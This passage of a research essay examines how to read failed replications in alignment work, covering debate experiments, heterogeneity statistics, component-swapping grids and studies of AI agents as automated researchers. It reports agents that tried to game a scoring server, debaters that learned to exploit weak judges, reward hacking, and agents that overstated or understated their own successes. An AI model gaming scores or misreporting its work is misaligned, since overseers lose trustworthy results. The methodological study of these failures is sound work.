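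Many researchers have continued to hide the text from the judge, as in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses QuALITY in the same way. Hiding the text is a convenient way to give debaters knowledge the judge lacks, and Michael's team argued that it resembles judging systems that know far more than the judge. But it also makes that knowledge unusually easy to pass on, since one well-chosen quotation can settle a question.

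Two experiments from 2026 show that debate can help when no text is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and another, the critic, say whether it agreed. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the first model defended its answer without a critic. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two.

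The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. This explanation is promising but needs more testing, since it rests on only five pairings. It would also account for some of the earlier failures. Kenton's team examined 12 errors by its strongest judge on a logic task and traced 11 to the judge's own faulty logic, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw.

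Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to Elasky's results, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique. This is better evidence that a weak judge benefits from a critic than that it benefits from a back-and-forth.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on little-known topics in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. About half the judges began with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The gain from debate is encouraging, but the final accuracy is not far above guessing. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the nine-point difference in final accuracy between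 debate and consultancy could easily be chance. Results for model judges were mixed. When no belief was induced, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant.

Human judges are also open to manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories in which one side sometimes used tricks such as needless jargon or fallacies. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. But the researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one model judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out the trick, and debate relies on opponents doing so.

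As a method for training AI, debate also has to work once the debaters have learned to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes models that learned to write a single argument without seeing their opponent's. Judges were more accurate with models trained for debate than with pairs of models trained as advisers, although the two formats were identical during the test. Competition in training may therefore improve arguments even if rebuttals add little afterwards. Carro and colleagues cite two training studies from 2026. In one, Wells and co-authors found that debate training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, Kenton and co-authors found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking occurs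 when a model gets high marks without doing the task as intended.

As of late 2026, debate can help without a hidden text, but the gains are less reliable. They seem to depend on whether the debaters know something that the judge can check and use.

### What the 2022 results support

At the time, the 2022 experiments supported only the conclusion that people who can look through a story and see snippets chosen by both sides do not answer noticeably better when they also read arguments. The single-turn paper said that its results were not strong evidence against debate in general, but the abstract of the two-turn paper concluded that "debate is not a helpful format" for reading-comprehension questions. This conclusion covered many versions of debate that nobody had tried, including ones in which the judge cannot see the story.

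The second failure ruled out the explanation that the first version failed only because it lacked a single round of counter-arguments. It could not rule out problems that both versions shared. In the earlier calculation with a 30% chance of a shared flaw, two failures lowered belief in an idea only from 0.5 to 0.36. A drop of that size would have justified some doubt about debate, but also another attempt with a different design.

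The broad conclusion is now known to be false, because debate helped judges answer questions from the same collection when they could not see the story. The narrow conclusion has not been overturned. No later team found that arguments made people more accurate when they had the story and both sides' snippets, and Khan's test with quotations alone is consistent with the 2022 result. The 2022 failures are still relevant to researchers who want to use debate where the judge can already see all the evidence.

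## When implementations disagree, how can the cause be found?

The teams that got debate to work had changed several things since 2022, and nobody has fully established which change mattered. To find such a cause, researchers should first check that the results of two implementations differ by more than chance. They then have to swap parts between the implementations until the difference appears or disappears.

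### How much do the results differ?

Suppose five teams implement the same idea and measure its gain over a baseline. They report gains of 6, 1, −2, 5 and 0 points, each with a standard error of 1.5.

If all five were estimating one true gain, the best estimate would be their average, 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 3.3. A reader who saw only this interval would conclude that the idea produces a small but reliable gain.

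The results are too far apart for that. A standard check adds up the squared distances from the average and divides by the squared standard error:

Q = (16 + 1 + 16 + 9 + 4) / 1.5² = 20.4

With one true gain, Q would average 4, which is one less than the number of results, and it would reach 20.4 only about four times in 10,000. *I²* converts Q into the share of the variation that sampling error does not explain:

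I² = (Q − 4) / Q = 80%

The *between-implementation standard deviation* estimates how much the implementations differ in points, which I² does not show because it is a percentage. The variance of the five results is 46/4 = 11.5, and subtracting the part due to sampling error (2.25) leaves 9.25. The square root of 9.25 gives an estimated standard deviation of about 3.0 points.

This second number is usually more useful. If every team halved its standard error but the true gains varied just as much, I² would rise to 94%. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, simulated ever larger medical trials and found that I² climbed towards 100% while the variation between trials stayed the same. A 2026 review, *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, adds that fixed cut-offs for I², such as 50%, have no theoretical justification.

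A *prediction interval* gives the range likely to contain the true gain of one more implementation of the same kind:

2.0 ± 3.18 × √(9.25 + 2.3), or roughly −9 to 13

Here 2.3 is the squared standard error of the average after accounting for differences between implementations, and 3.18 is the multiplier for so few results. The next team could therefore see anything from a nine-point loss to a thirteen-point gain. The average is also less certain than it seemed, with an interval of about −2 to 6 instead of 0.7 to 3.3.

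Five attempts are too few to estimate heterogeneity well. In this example, the 95% interval for the between-implementation standard deviation runs from 1.4 to 9.6 points, if the true gains follow a bell curve. I² can also be biased. von Hippel (2015) calculated the bias for seven studies in *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*. I² is 12 percentage points too high on average when there is no true heterogeneity, and can be 28 points too low when the true I² is 80%.

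The five results also seem to fall into two groups, 5 and 6 in one and −2, 0 and 1 in the other. Anyone who looks for something that the two successful teams had in common will probably find it. If the teams differed in 20 irrelevant yes-or-no choices, each made at random, there is a 72% chance that at least one choice would separate the successes perfectly from the failures. *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals* warns that a high I² can lead authors to try every possible subgroup, a practice known for producing findings that nobody can replicate. Such a match gives researchers something to test, but it does not establish the cause.

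### Reproducing the other team's success

Repeat studies often change so much that a disagreement has many possible causes. Liang, Marriott and Purchase (2026), in *Replication Studies*, compared 86 repeat studies about charts and other visualisations with the originals. They looked at seven aspects besides the data, such as the task, the participants and the analysis. At least 50 of the repeats changed six or seven of them.

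Repeats fully agreed with the original result 58% of the time when the team shared a member with the original team, and 43% of the time when it was independent. People from the original team may know details that the paper left out, or they may repeat the original mistakes. We can't tell from these figures which explains the gap, and the two groups of teams also differed in what they studied.

A team that got a negative result should begin by running the successful version unchanged, as a positive control. If the team gets the reported gain, it can change one part at a time towards its own version and see where the gain disappears. If the team doesn't get the gain, either the original result or the team's setup is at fault, and it is too early to compare the two methods.

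*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) shows how much such a control can reveal. Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt LeWorldModel, a network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change after each action, so that a program can plan ahead. In the model's simplest test, an agent has to reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. The original paper reported success on about 87% of goals.

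Before reporting scores for any new model, Singh ran the original team's released model. The paper's appendix and the released code specified different tests. In the code, the goal was a position 25 frames later in a recorded episode, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it. The released model succeeded 84% of the time with those settings, but only 14% with the appendix's settings of 100 frames and 150 steps. Someone who had followed the appendix could easily have reported a failed replication.

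Singh also found four steps in the source code that the configuration files left out. For example, Singh's first version gave the model only one of every five actions but had it predict the effect of all five. Correcting all four steps at once cut the prediction error on new data by a factor of 36, but this comparison doesn't show how much each correction contributed.

### Swapping parts in a grid

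Suppose team A gained 6 points and team B gained nothing, and the teams suspect that either the code or the training data caused the difference. They already have results for each team's code with its own data. They can complete a two-by-two grid with two more experiments, each running one team's code with the other team's data. The table shows two possible sets of results.

| | A's code, A's data | A's code, B's data | B's code, A's data | B's code, B's data |
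|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code is the main cause | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| The code and data work only together | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, A's code adds five points with either dataset, and A's data adds one point with either code. In the bottom row, A's code adds five points with A's data and none with B's. Statisticians call this dependence of the code's effect on the data an *interaction*, and its size here is 5 − 0 = 5 points.

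An interaction can mislead teams that don't run every combination in the grid. If team B replaced only the code in its own version, it would gain nothing, and if it replaced only the data, it would gain one point. It would conclude that neither matters much. Team A would lose nearly all of its gain by replacing either one, and could conclude that each was responsible for almost all of the gain.

Interactions are also harder to measure. If each result has a standard error of 1.5, the interaction has a standard error of 3.0, so a five-point interaction could easily be chance. Halving that error takes four times as many runs. The number of combinations doubles with each additional part, from four for two parts to 32 for five, so it makes sense to start with swaps that require no new training.

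The evaluation is usually the cheapest part to swap, because each team can score the other's finished model. Singh's results form such a grid:

| Model | Goal 25 frames later, 50 steps | Goal 100 frames later, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original team's released model | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 94% | 26% |
| Singh's earlier model | 78% | 80% |

With 50 episodes per score, the differences in the middle column could be chance. In the right-hand column, however, the model that had looked worst has by far the highest score. Singh blamed the dataset for the released model's low score there, because the recording program had run out of time in almost all the episodes long enough to supply such a goal. But the earlier model reached 80% of the same goals, so the dataset cannot be the whole explanation.

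### Precedents from machine learning

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, has a longer history of such investigations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm, TRPO, in three codebases with the same settings. When controlling a simulated cheetah, it scored 1,939 in the original code, 834 in a second codebase and 205 in a third. With a hopping robot, the third codebase did about as well as the original. The team also split ten runs that differed only in their random seeds into two groups of five, and the groups' learning curves differed significantly. Researchers therefore need to know how much one implementation's results vary between seeds before they attribute a disagreement to the code.

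In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) investigated why a newer algorithm, PPO, outperformed TRPO. PPO's standard code contained small additions, such as rescaling the rewards, that the TRPO code lacked. Many researchers, however, credited PPO's success to clipping, its method of limiting how far each update can change the agent's behaviour, which TRPO limits in a different way. To separate the two explanations, the team tested both algorithms with and without the additions.

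On the hopping robot, PPO with these additions beat TRPO without them by 470 points. Giving TRPO the additions raised its score by 423, so they could account for most of the difference. The results for a simulated humanoid were stranger:

| Humanoid score | Without the additions | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 586 | 1,030 |
| PPO | 674 | 806 |

On the humanoid task, PPO did better than TRPO without the additions and worse with them, and the 95% intervals for the two algorithms did not overlap in either case. These results contradict Engstrom and colleagues' statement that the choice of algorithm did not seem to matter significantly on any task once the additions were held fixed. Tuning may explain part of TRPO's lead with the additions, because the team searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO but used the standard set for PPO.

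*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes a similar case, in which Tucker and co-authors found that the gains credited to another new method came from implementation details.

Swapping can also leave a disagreement partly unexplained. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. Three implementations reached superhuman scores in half of their runs, and the other two in fewer than 15%. Even those three differed significantly in nine games, when about three would be expected by chance.

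The team found three differences in the code of the good versions and removed them one at a time. Removing the first two had no effect. The third was that one version let each game run longer than the others. When the team imposed the same limit on all versions, that version's score on Atlantis fell from about 2.1 million to 850,000, close to the other two versions' scores, and the disagreement disappeared in three of the nine games where the versions had differed. The disagreements in the other six remain unexplained. Some may be due to chance, but in Chopper Command one version scored about 900 and the others more than 5,500. Removing one difference at a time may also have missed a cause that depends on two of them together.

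### Was the tuning fair?

Giving two implementations the same settings may not make a comparison fair, because the settings may suit only one of them. When Hundal's team repeated an earlier study of the best settings for another algorithm, using a different implementation, two of the three conclusions it checked changed. It is fairer to run the same search for good settings on each version. When Engstrom's team tested PPO with all 16 combinations of four additions, it searched for the best learning rate for each combination.

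In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed improvements to the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, and deliberately kept the settings fixed. They found that most of the changes brought no meaningful gain. To check whether bugs were the cause, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

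To check whether poor tuning had caused the failure, they tried 25 configurations of one failed design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Tuning reduced its loss, a measure of error, from 2.40 to 2.265, closing about 60% of the gap with the ordinary Transformer, whose loss was 2.182. The improvement came from making the model slightly larger and cutting the repetitions from 16 to 2, which removed much of what made the design distinctive.

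Narang and colleagues argued that a useful improvement should work without special tuning. That is a reasonable standard for engineers, but it changes the claim under test. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that these changes help with standard settings, but weaker evidence that they can't help at all.

The team also rejected the idea that their codebase was too unusual, since it had produced excellent results elsewhere. But a good codebase can still suit some methods better than others, and several of the changes that did help had been invented in that codebase. The team sensibly recommended trying new ideas in several unrelated codebases.

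In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and larger models, again without tuning each change. Only two gains survived a correction for the number of comparisons. The failure of one design, HyperConnections, is weak evidence against the full version because the shared code could not support part of the original method.

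Implementations can also disagree because they use different measures. Replacing one standard component with a sigmoid function raised the model's loss by only 2.4% but lowered its average score on 12 benchmarks by 16 percentage points. A team that measured loss and a team that measured benchmark scores could reach different conclusions about this change without either making a mistake.

### Agreeing on a deciding test

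Teams that still disagree can choose an experiment together and write down what each expects, an approach psychologists call adversarial collaboration. In the first grid, someone who blames the code might predict a gain of 5 for A's code with B's data, while someone who blames the data predicts about 0. With a standard error of 1.5, a result of 2.5 would not settle the disagreement, so they should agree in advance on enough runs to tell the predictions apart and on what each would concede.

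This approach would suit the proposal that pooling helps SAE probes only when the evidence is spread across a prompt, because that proposal predicts where pooling should help. Teams can make similar agreements before they build anything.

Writing predictions down in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result. Before one training run, Singh recorded a prediction and what each outcome would mean, and the prediction was wrong. But planning a test in advance doesn't guarantee that its result will generalize. In another experiment, Singh preregistered a test of whether the planner would reach goals in the other room less often than equally distant goals in the same room. It reached 79.1% of same-room goals and 40.0% of other-room goals, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

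When Singh corrected the scale of the actions given to the same model, the difference fell from 39.1 to 12.7 percentage points. With the corrected model, it was −6.4, not distinguishable from zero. That model reached only 17.7% of the goals overall, so a real difference might have been harder to see. Preregistration had prevented Singh from choosing the analysis to fit the result, but it could not show that the result depended on one model and how Singh ran it.

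### When does a cause rescue an idea?

If researchers find out why an implementation failed, they can restate the idea with a limit, such as "this works if the training data is clean". But every failure differs from every success in some way, so a committed supporter can always find a condition that was missing. A correct explanation should also predict the result of a test nobody has run, as Le Verrier's explanation of Uranus's orbit predicted where Neptune would be found.

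Suppose someone notices that the teams that gained 5 and 6 points had filtered their training data and the other three had not. If filtering is the cause, the team that scored −2 should gain about 5 points once it filters its data too. That team should also rerun its unfiltered version, because the lowest of several results tends to be partly bad luck. If only the filtered version improves, the result supports a narrower claim, that the idea works with filtered data. If neither improves and a supporter of the idea replies that filtering helps only in larger models, that is a new claim and needs its own test.

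Correcting the data handling spread the model's internal representation over about 68 dimensions instead of 19. Singh guessed that the extra dimensions held information about movement. If so, a simple probe should have been better at reading actions from the corrected model. It was no better, so Singh dropped that explanation and reported the change without one.

HybridNorm, Zhao's other surviving change, improved a model with 1.2 billion parameters, but training broke down in all three attempts at three billion. The breakdowns were similar, so bad luck is an unlikely cause. Zhao and colleagues blamed a known instability that grows with the number of layers and appears at high learning rates. If they are right, a lower learning rate should let the larger model train. No one has yet run this decisive test, so it is still unclear why HybridNorm worked only in the smaller model.

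A well-tested limit can still leave an idea with little practical use. For example, weak-to-strong training has failed on mismatched data. Researchers can still defend theидea by limiting the claim to cases where the data match, but human supervisors may often be unable to ensure that they do.

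## Can AI agents supply the independent attempts?

Tracing a disagreement to its cause takes many runs, but most alignment ideas get only a few attempts because each can take a team weeks. AI agents that write code, run experiments and read the results can now make hundreds of attempts in a few days. Those attempts add less when the agents often fail for the same reasons.

### Nine agents on one problem

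In April 2026, Wen and colleagues published an experiment in which nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong training. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student had four billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. Their best result was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23, where 1 would match training on correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their 800 total hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

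Each agent chose its own experiments and sent its predictions to a server, which returned a score. In this study and its successor, some agents tried to game the score, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

The agents had advantages over the two researchers they were compared with. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working time. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many scores on the same test data.

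One agent reached a PGR of 0.93 with a method that used contrast-consistent search, which Farquhar's team had shown to be an unreliable way to find what a model knows. The agent used the search only to judge which weak labels to trust, and combined it with several other steps. The method's success is therefore little evidence for the original claim, but it shows that a discredited technique can be part of a successful method.

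### Why the agents converged

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague direction. They suggested interpretability tools to one, for example, and reweighting the training data to another. For comparison, they ran nine more agents without separate directions. Claude then sorted every idea from both groups into eleven families of methods, so the researchers could track how widely the agents explored.

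The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few families of methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Those with directions continued to work on a wider range of methods and made faster progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that the undirected group still achieved almost three times the human baseline.

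Convergence matters even more when the agents fail. If nine agents all try self-training and none succeeds, the failures are evidence about self-training but provide little evidence about the broader idea that a strong model can learn from a weak one.

The agents in both groups could also read one another's findings on a shared forum and download one another's code, so each group was searching as a team rather than running independent trials. An early success could draw the other agents towards the same approach, and a bug in popular code could spread to the agents that downloaded it.

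Sharing probably wasn't the only cause of convergence. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and these were also skewed towards a few directions such as self-training. Copies of one model seem to lean towards the same ideas even before they have results to share.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers next applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, so selection on the original test data cannot explain most of its success. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, which were much poorer for code.

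A further test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, well below the best.

The researchers doubt that this failure reflects a fundamental limit. The method corrects weak labels by combining them with the strong model's own preferences, and the preferences they extracted from Sonnet 4 were too faint to correct much. They tried only one of the agents' ideas and only one way of extracting preferences, which was to make the model choose between A and B in a single token, without reasoning first.

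These are good reasons not to give up the method, and someone could test the main one by letting the model reason before it chooses. But the researchers also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on. If so, more failures of this kind are likely.

### Human ideas that their authors could not revise

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per method. Each method's score combined its improvements on three to five benchmarks and was zero if any benchmark failed to improve.

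The top-scoring method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For a human comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. Chen's team implemented each idea as written and trained it with three random seeds. The researchers could not revise their ideas in response to the results.

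The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

Those zeros are only weak evidence against the ideas, because each idea was implemented once, by people other than its author, and never improved. The agents' result, by contrast, was the best of roughly 150 methods per problem, and the agents could see earlier scores before proposing the next method. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

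They also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and told the agents to build each idea faithfully, then improve on it. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents could switch to a different method after giving the human idea a fair try, so a good final score does not show that the idea itself worked.

In an experiment on jailbreaks, five agents that began with five different human ideas at first made more varied proposals than agents that all began with the same idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, recent proposals were about as varied as a set in which 92% belong to one family and the rest to another. In the April study, separate directions had preserved variety. The two studies used different models, tasks and instructions, so it is unclear why the effect lasted in one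 and faded in the other.

Agents working on the same problem often settled on one training method. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each problem. Human teams that read the same papers could settle on the same methods, so the agents' failures may also overlap with those of earlier human attempts.

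### When the agents are analysts

Researchers have also used agents to repeat many-analyst studies, in which human teams often drew different conclusions from the same data. With agents, researchers can vary the model or the prompt and leave everything else unchanged.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports about 5,000 analyses from four models. The researchers used three datasets, including the one on football referees, and told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the analyses and rejected a third of them. The remaining estimates still varied widely, and on a dataset about television news and political views they differed in direction.

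The prompts ranged from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that urged the agent to search for supporting results. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two prompts, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect. A strongly worded prompt can therefore push a population of agents towards the same conclusion. Agents can also agree because they have memorised the answer. In pilot runs, some repeated the published findings on referees without analysing the data.

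Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, repeated identical prompts instead. They gave six models a task on public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, with ten attempts for each combination of model, prompt style and temperature, or 480 in all. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and results varied even when it was set to zero. The estimates fell into clusters, which they trace to choices in preparing the data, such as how to treat missing values.

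Other faults recurred every time. Google's Gemini Flash 3 always produced the expected files when it received the whole task in one prompt. But when the task was split into five steps, all 40 attempts failed at the second step because the code handled a file path incorrectly. Those 40 failures provide hardly more evidence than one failure would about whether the model can do the analysis. Cui and Alexander recommend repeating any such analysis and using models from at least two companies.

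*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) offers the closest comparison with human teams. It had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in a stock-market fund, following the design of the finance study with 164 human teams. The agents disagreed because of much the same choices that lead people to disagree. For example, they found that trading volume rose by about 6.1% a year when they measured it in dollars, but fell by 4.6% when they counted shares.

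But the agents used a narrower range of methods. All 150 fitted a trend line by ordinary regression, and none used an approach based on relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had chosen. This may be partly because the instructions specified an average change per year.

The agents' choices also depended on the model. Among agents running Claude Sonnet, 87% used one statistic to measure market efficiency, while every agent running Claude Opus used another. In a check with OpenAI's Codex models, 34 of 35 agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A second model family can therefore introduce different choices, even if its own agents are just as uniform.

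Gao and Xiao also tested what happens when agents learn from others. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports sharply reduced disagreement among those using the same kind of measure, but apparently because they imitated the reports. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement reached by imitation adds no independent support for a conclusion.

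### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several model families helps only if their mistakes differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

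Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 49% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The measure can also account for each model's confidence.

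Goel's team compared 130 models and found that more capable models were more similar to other companies' models. The team also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like the judges' own, even after accounting for accuracy. An AI auditor may therefore overlook faults that it shares with the agents it checks. In Bertran's study, the auditor was the same model as one of the four analysts.

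Two models can agree on a wrong answer without being especially similar to each other. One wrong option may mislead almost every model, or the answer key may be wrong, so that accurate models agree on an answer marked incorrect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) isolates what is specific to each pair by comparing the pair's agreement with how often the other models tested choose the same wrong answer. But when judging a set of failed attempts, a wrong option that misleads every model is at least as serious a problem.

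These studies measured answers to test questions, not research decisions, and the two from 2025 covered models much weaker than today's. They do not show how often agents from different companies would make the same mistake when building an alignment method. But they are good reason not to assume that using agents from different companies guarantees independent attempts.

### Can agents rebuild a published method?

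An agent's failure is also weak evidence against an idea if the agent would probably have failed even if the idea were sound. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents reproduce results from 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Four agents attempted each paper once. The table shows the best agent's success rate for each level of help from the paper's authors.

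| What the authors released | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The most common agent error, in 63 of the 400 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46 runs, the agent ran the wrong experiment. More computing time would probably not have helped much, since failed runs used only 29% of their allowance on average. In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but did not reproduce the published result. No human team had repeated the experiments on the same computers, so it is unclear whether the agent, chance or the original paper was responsible.

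The agents' own counts of their successes were unreliable, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. One agent claimed 43 successes, but the AI auditor confirmed ten of them. Another claimed 19, but the auditor counted 27.

Salunkhe's team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the strongest agents might do considerably better. But the results give a rough estimate of p, the chance that an attempt at a sound idea succeeds. If p is 0.15, one failure lowers belief in an idea only from 0.50 to 0.46.

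### When are a hundred failures worth more than one?

Repeating an agent run can be worthwhile because a single run is so unreliable. Suppose a sound idea has a 15% chance of working in each run if nothing is wrong with the setup (the agent model, prompt and starting code). Each setup has a 30% chance of a fault that makes all its runs fail, and there is a 10% chance of a fault common to every setup, such as a bad benchmark. These invented figures, with a prior belief of 0.5 that the idea is sound, give the following results.

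| Failed runs | Belief that the idea is sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 20 in one setup | 0.28 |
| 100 in one setup | 0.27 |
| 20 divided among four setups | 0.18 |
| 100 divided among four setups | 0.10 |

The first 20 runs in one setup largely rule out bad luck, and the next 80 add almost nothing. Twenty failures spread over four setups are stronger evidence against the idea than a hundred in one. The advantage would be smaller if the setups tended to share faults, as research on correlated errors suggests they might.

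The easiest change is a new prompt. It can remove a fault like the one that stopped Gemini 40 times, and it can send agents towards different ideas, at least for a while. Switching to a new model family also changes the agents' habits. In both cases, the agents need to work without seeing one another's results.

Wen's agents all began with the same helper functions and baseline code, so a mistake there could have affected every attempt. Writing the code separately removes that risk, but separately written programs can still fail together, as the AI agents' programs did in Ron's study.

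Adding more agents or model families cannot correct a misleading benchmark. Chen and colleagues had three teams of agents work on jailbreaks, with each team scored on a single benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods, and every team improved on its own benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's best method on benchmarks that team had not used, the average change was close to zero. These were shared false successes, but a benchmark that misses real improvements could likewise produce hundreds of shared failures.

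The model being trained matters for the same reason. Wen and colleagues found that methods using reinforcement learning mostly failed in their experiments. They attribute this to the limited abilities of the small models and think such methods might work on more capable ones. Every agent trained the same small model, so further failures with it would not have tested that explanation.

One clear advantage of agents over human teams is that the system can record every attempt, including the ones nobody would have written up, so a reader can know how many there were. Chen and colleagues also made each agent describe its method before seeing the result, and the agent could not change that description afterwards.

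With such records, many failures can be strong evidence against a narrow claim. In one experiment on sycophancy, Chen's team restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, but let them construct almost any data they liked. The agents tried more than 150 methods, and the best closed 4.5% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Agents without the restriction closed 26.4%, using the same model and benchmarks. When the team allowed one technique besides supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to match the output probabilities of another version of itself, agents closed 18.7%.

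Much larger gains were therefore possible with these benchmarks and this model, so the failures are good evidence that supervised fine-tuning alone achieves little in this setting. They are weaker evidence about larger models or longer training. The team also ran each condition only once, and the agents shared their findings, so the 150 failures might still reflect one unproductive line of search.

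## How should a set of attempts be designed so that joint failure is informative?

Hundreds of attempts by AI agents can all fail because of one bad benchmark. An organiser who plans the attempts as a set can decide what they share, which makes a joint failure harder to explain away. Psychologists and neuroscientists have run several large projects this way, and their disputes show which parts of the plan matter most.

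### A protocol

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether steering vectors can make language models more truthful than a good prompt can. The plan could have eight steps:

1. State the claim and what would count as its failure. For example, the claim fails if no team's vector beats the best prompt by at least three percentage points on new questions. Without a threshold, supporters can call a one-point gain a success and critics can call it a failure.
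2. Say which features an implementation must have to count as a test. Here, it must change the model's activations and leave its weights alone. Supporters then can't dismiss a failed version afterwards as not really steering.
3. Require a positive control. Each team first reproduces a steering effect that others have confirmed, and the organiser checks that the benchmark gives a higher score to a model known to be more truthful. Otherwise a failure may only mean that nobody could have detected a success.
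4. List the components most likely to be at fault, such as the benchmark and the source of training examples, and vary them on purpose. One bad component then can't sink every attempt.
5. Fix the tuning budget for the method and the baseline, for example at 50 configurations each. If one gets more, the comparison partly measures effort.
6. Register every attempt before it starts, so that readers can count the teams that dropped out or reported nothing.
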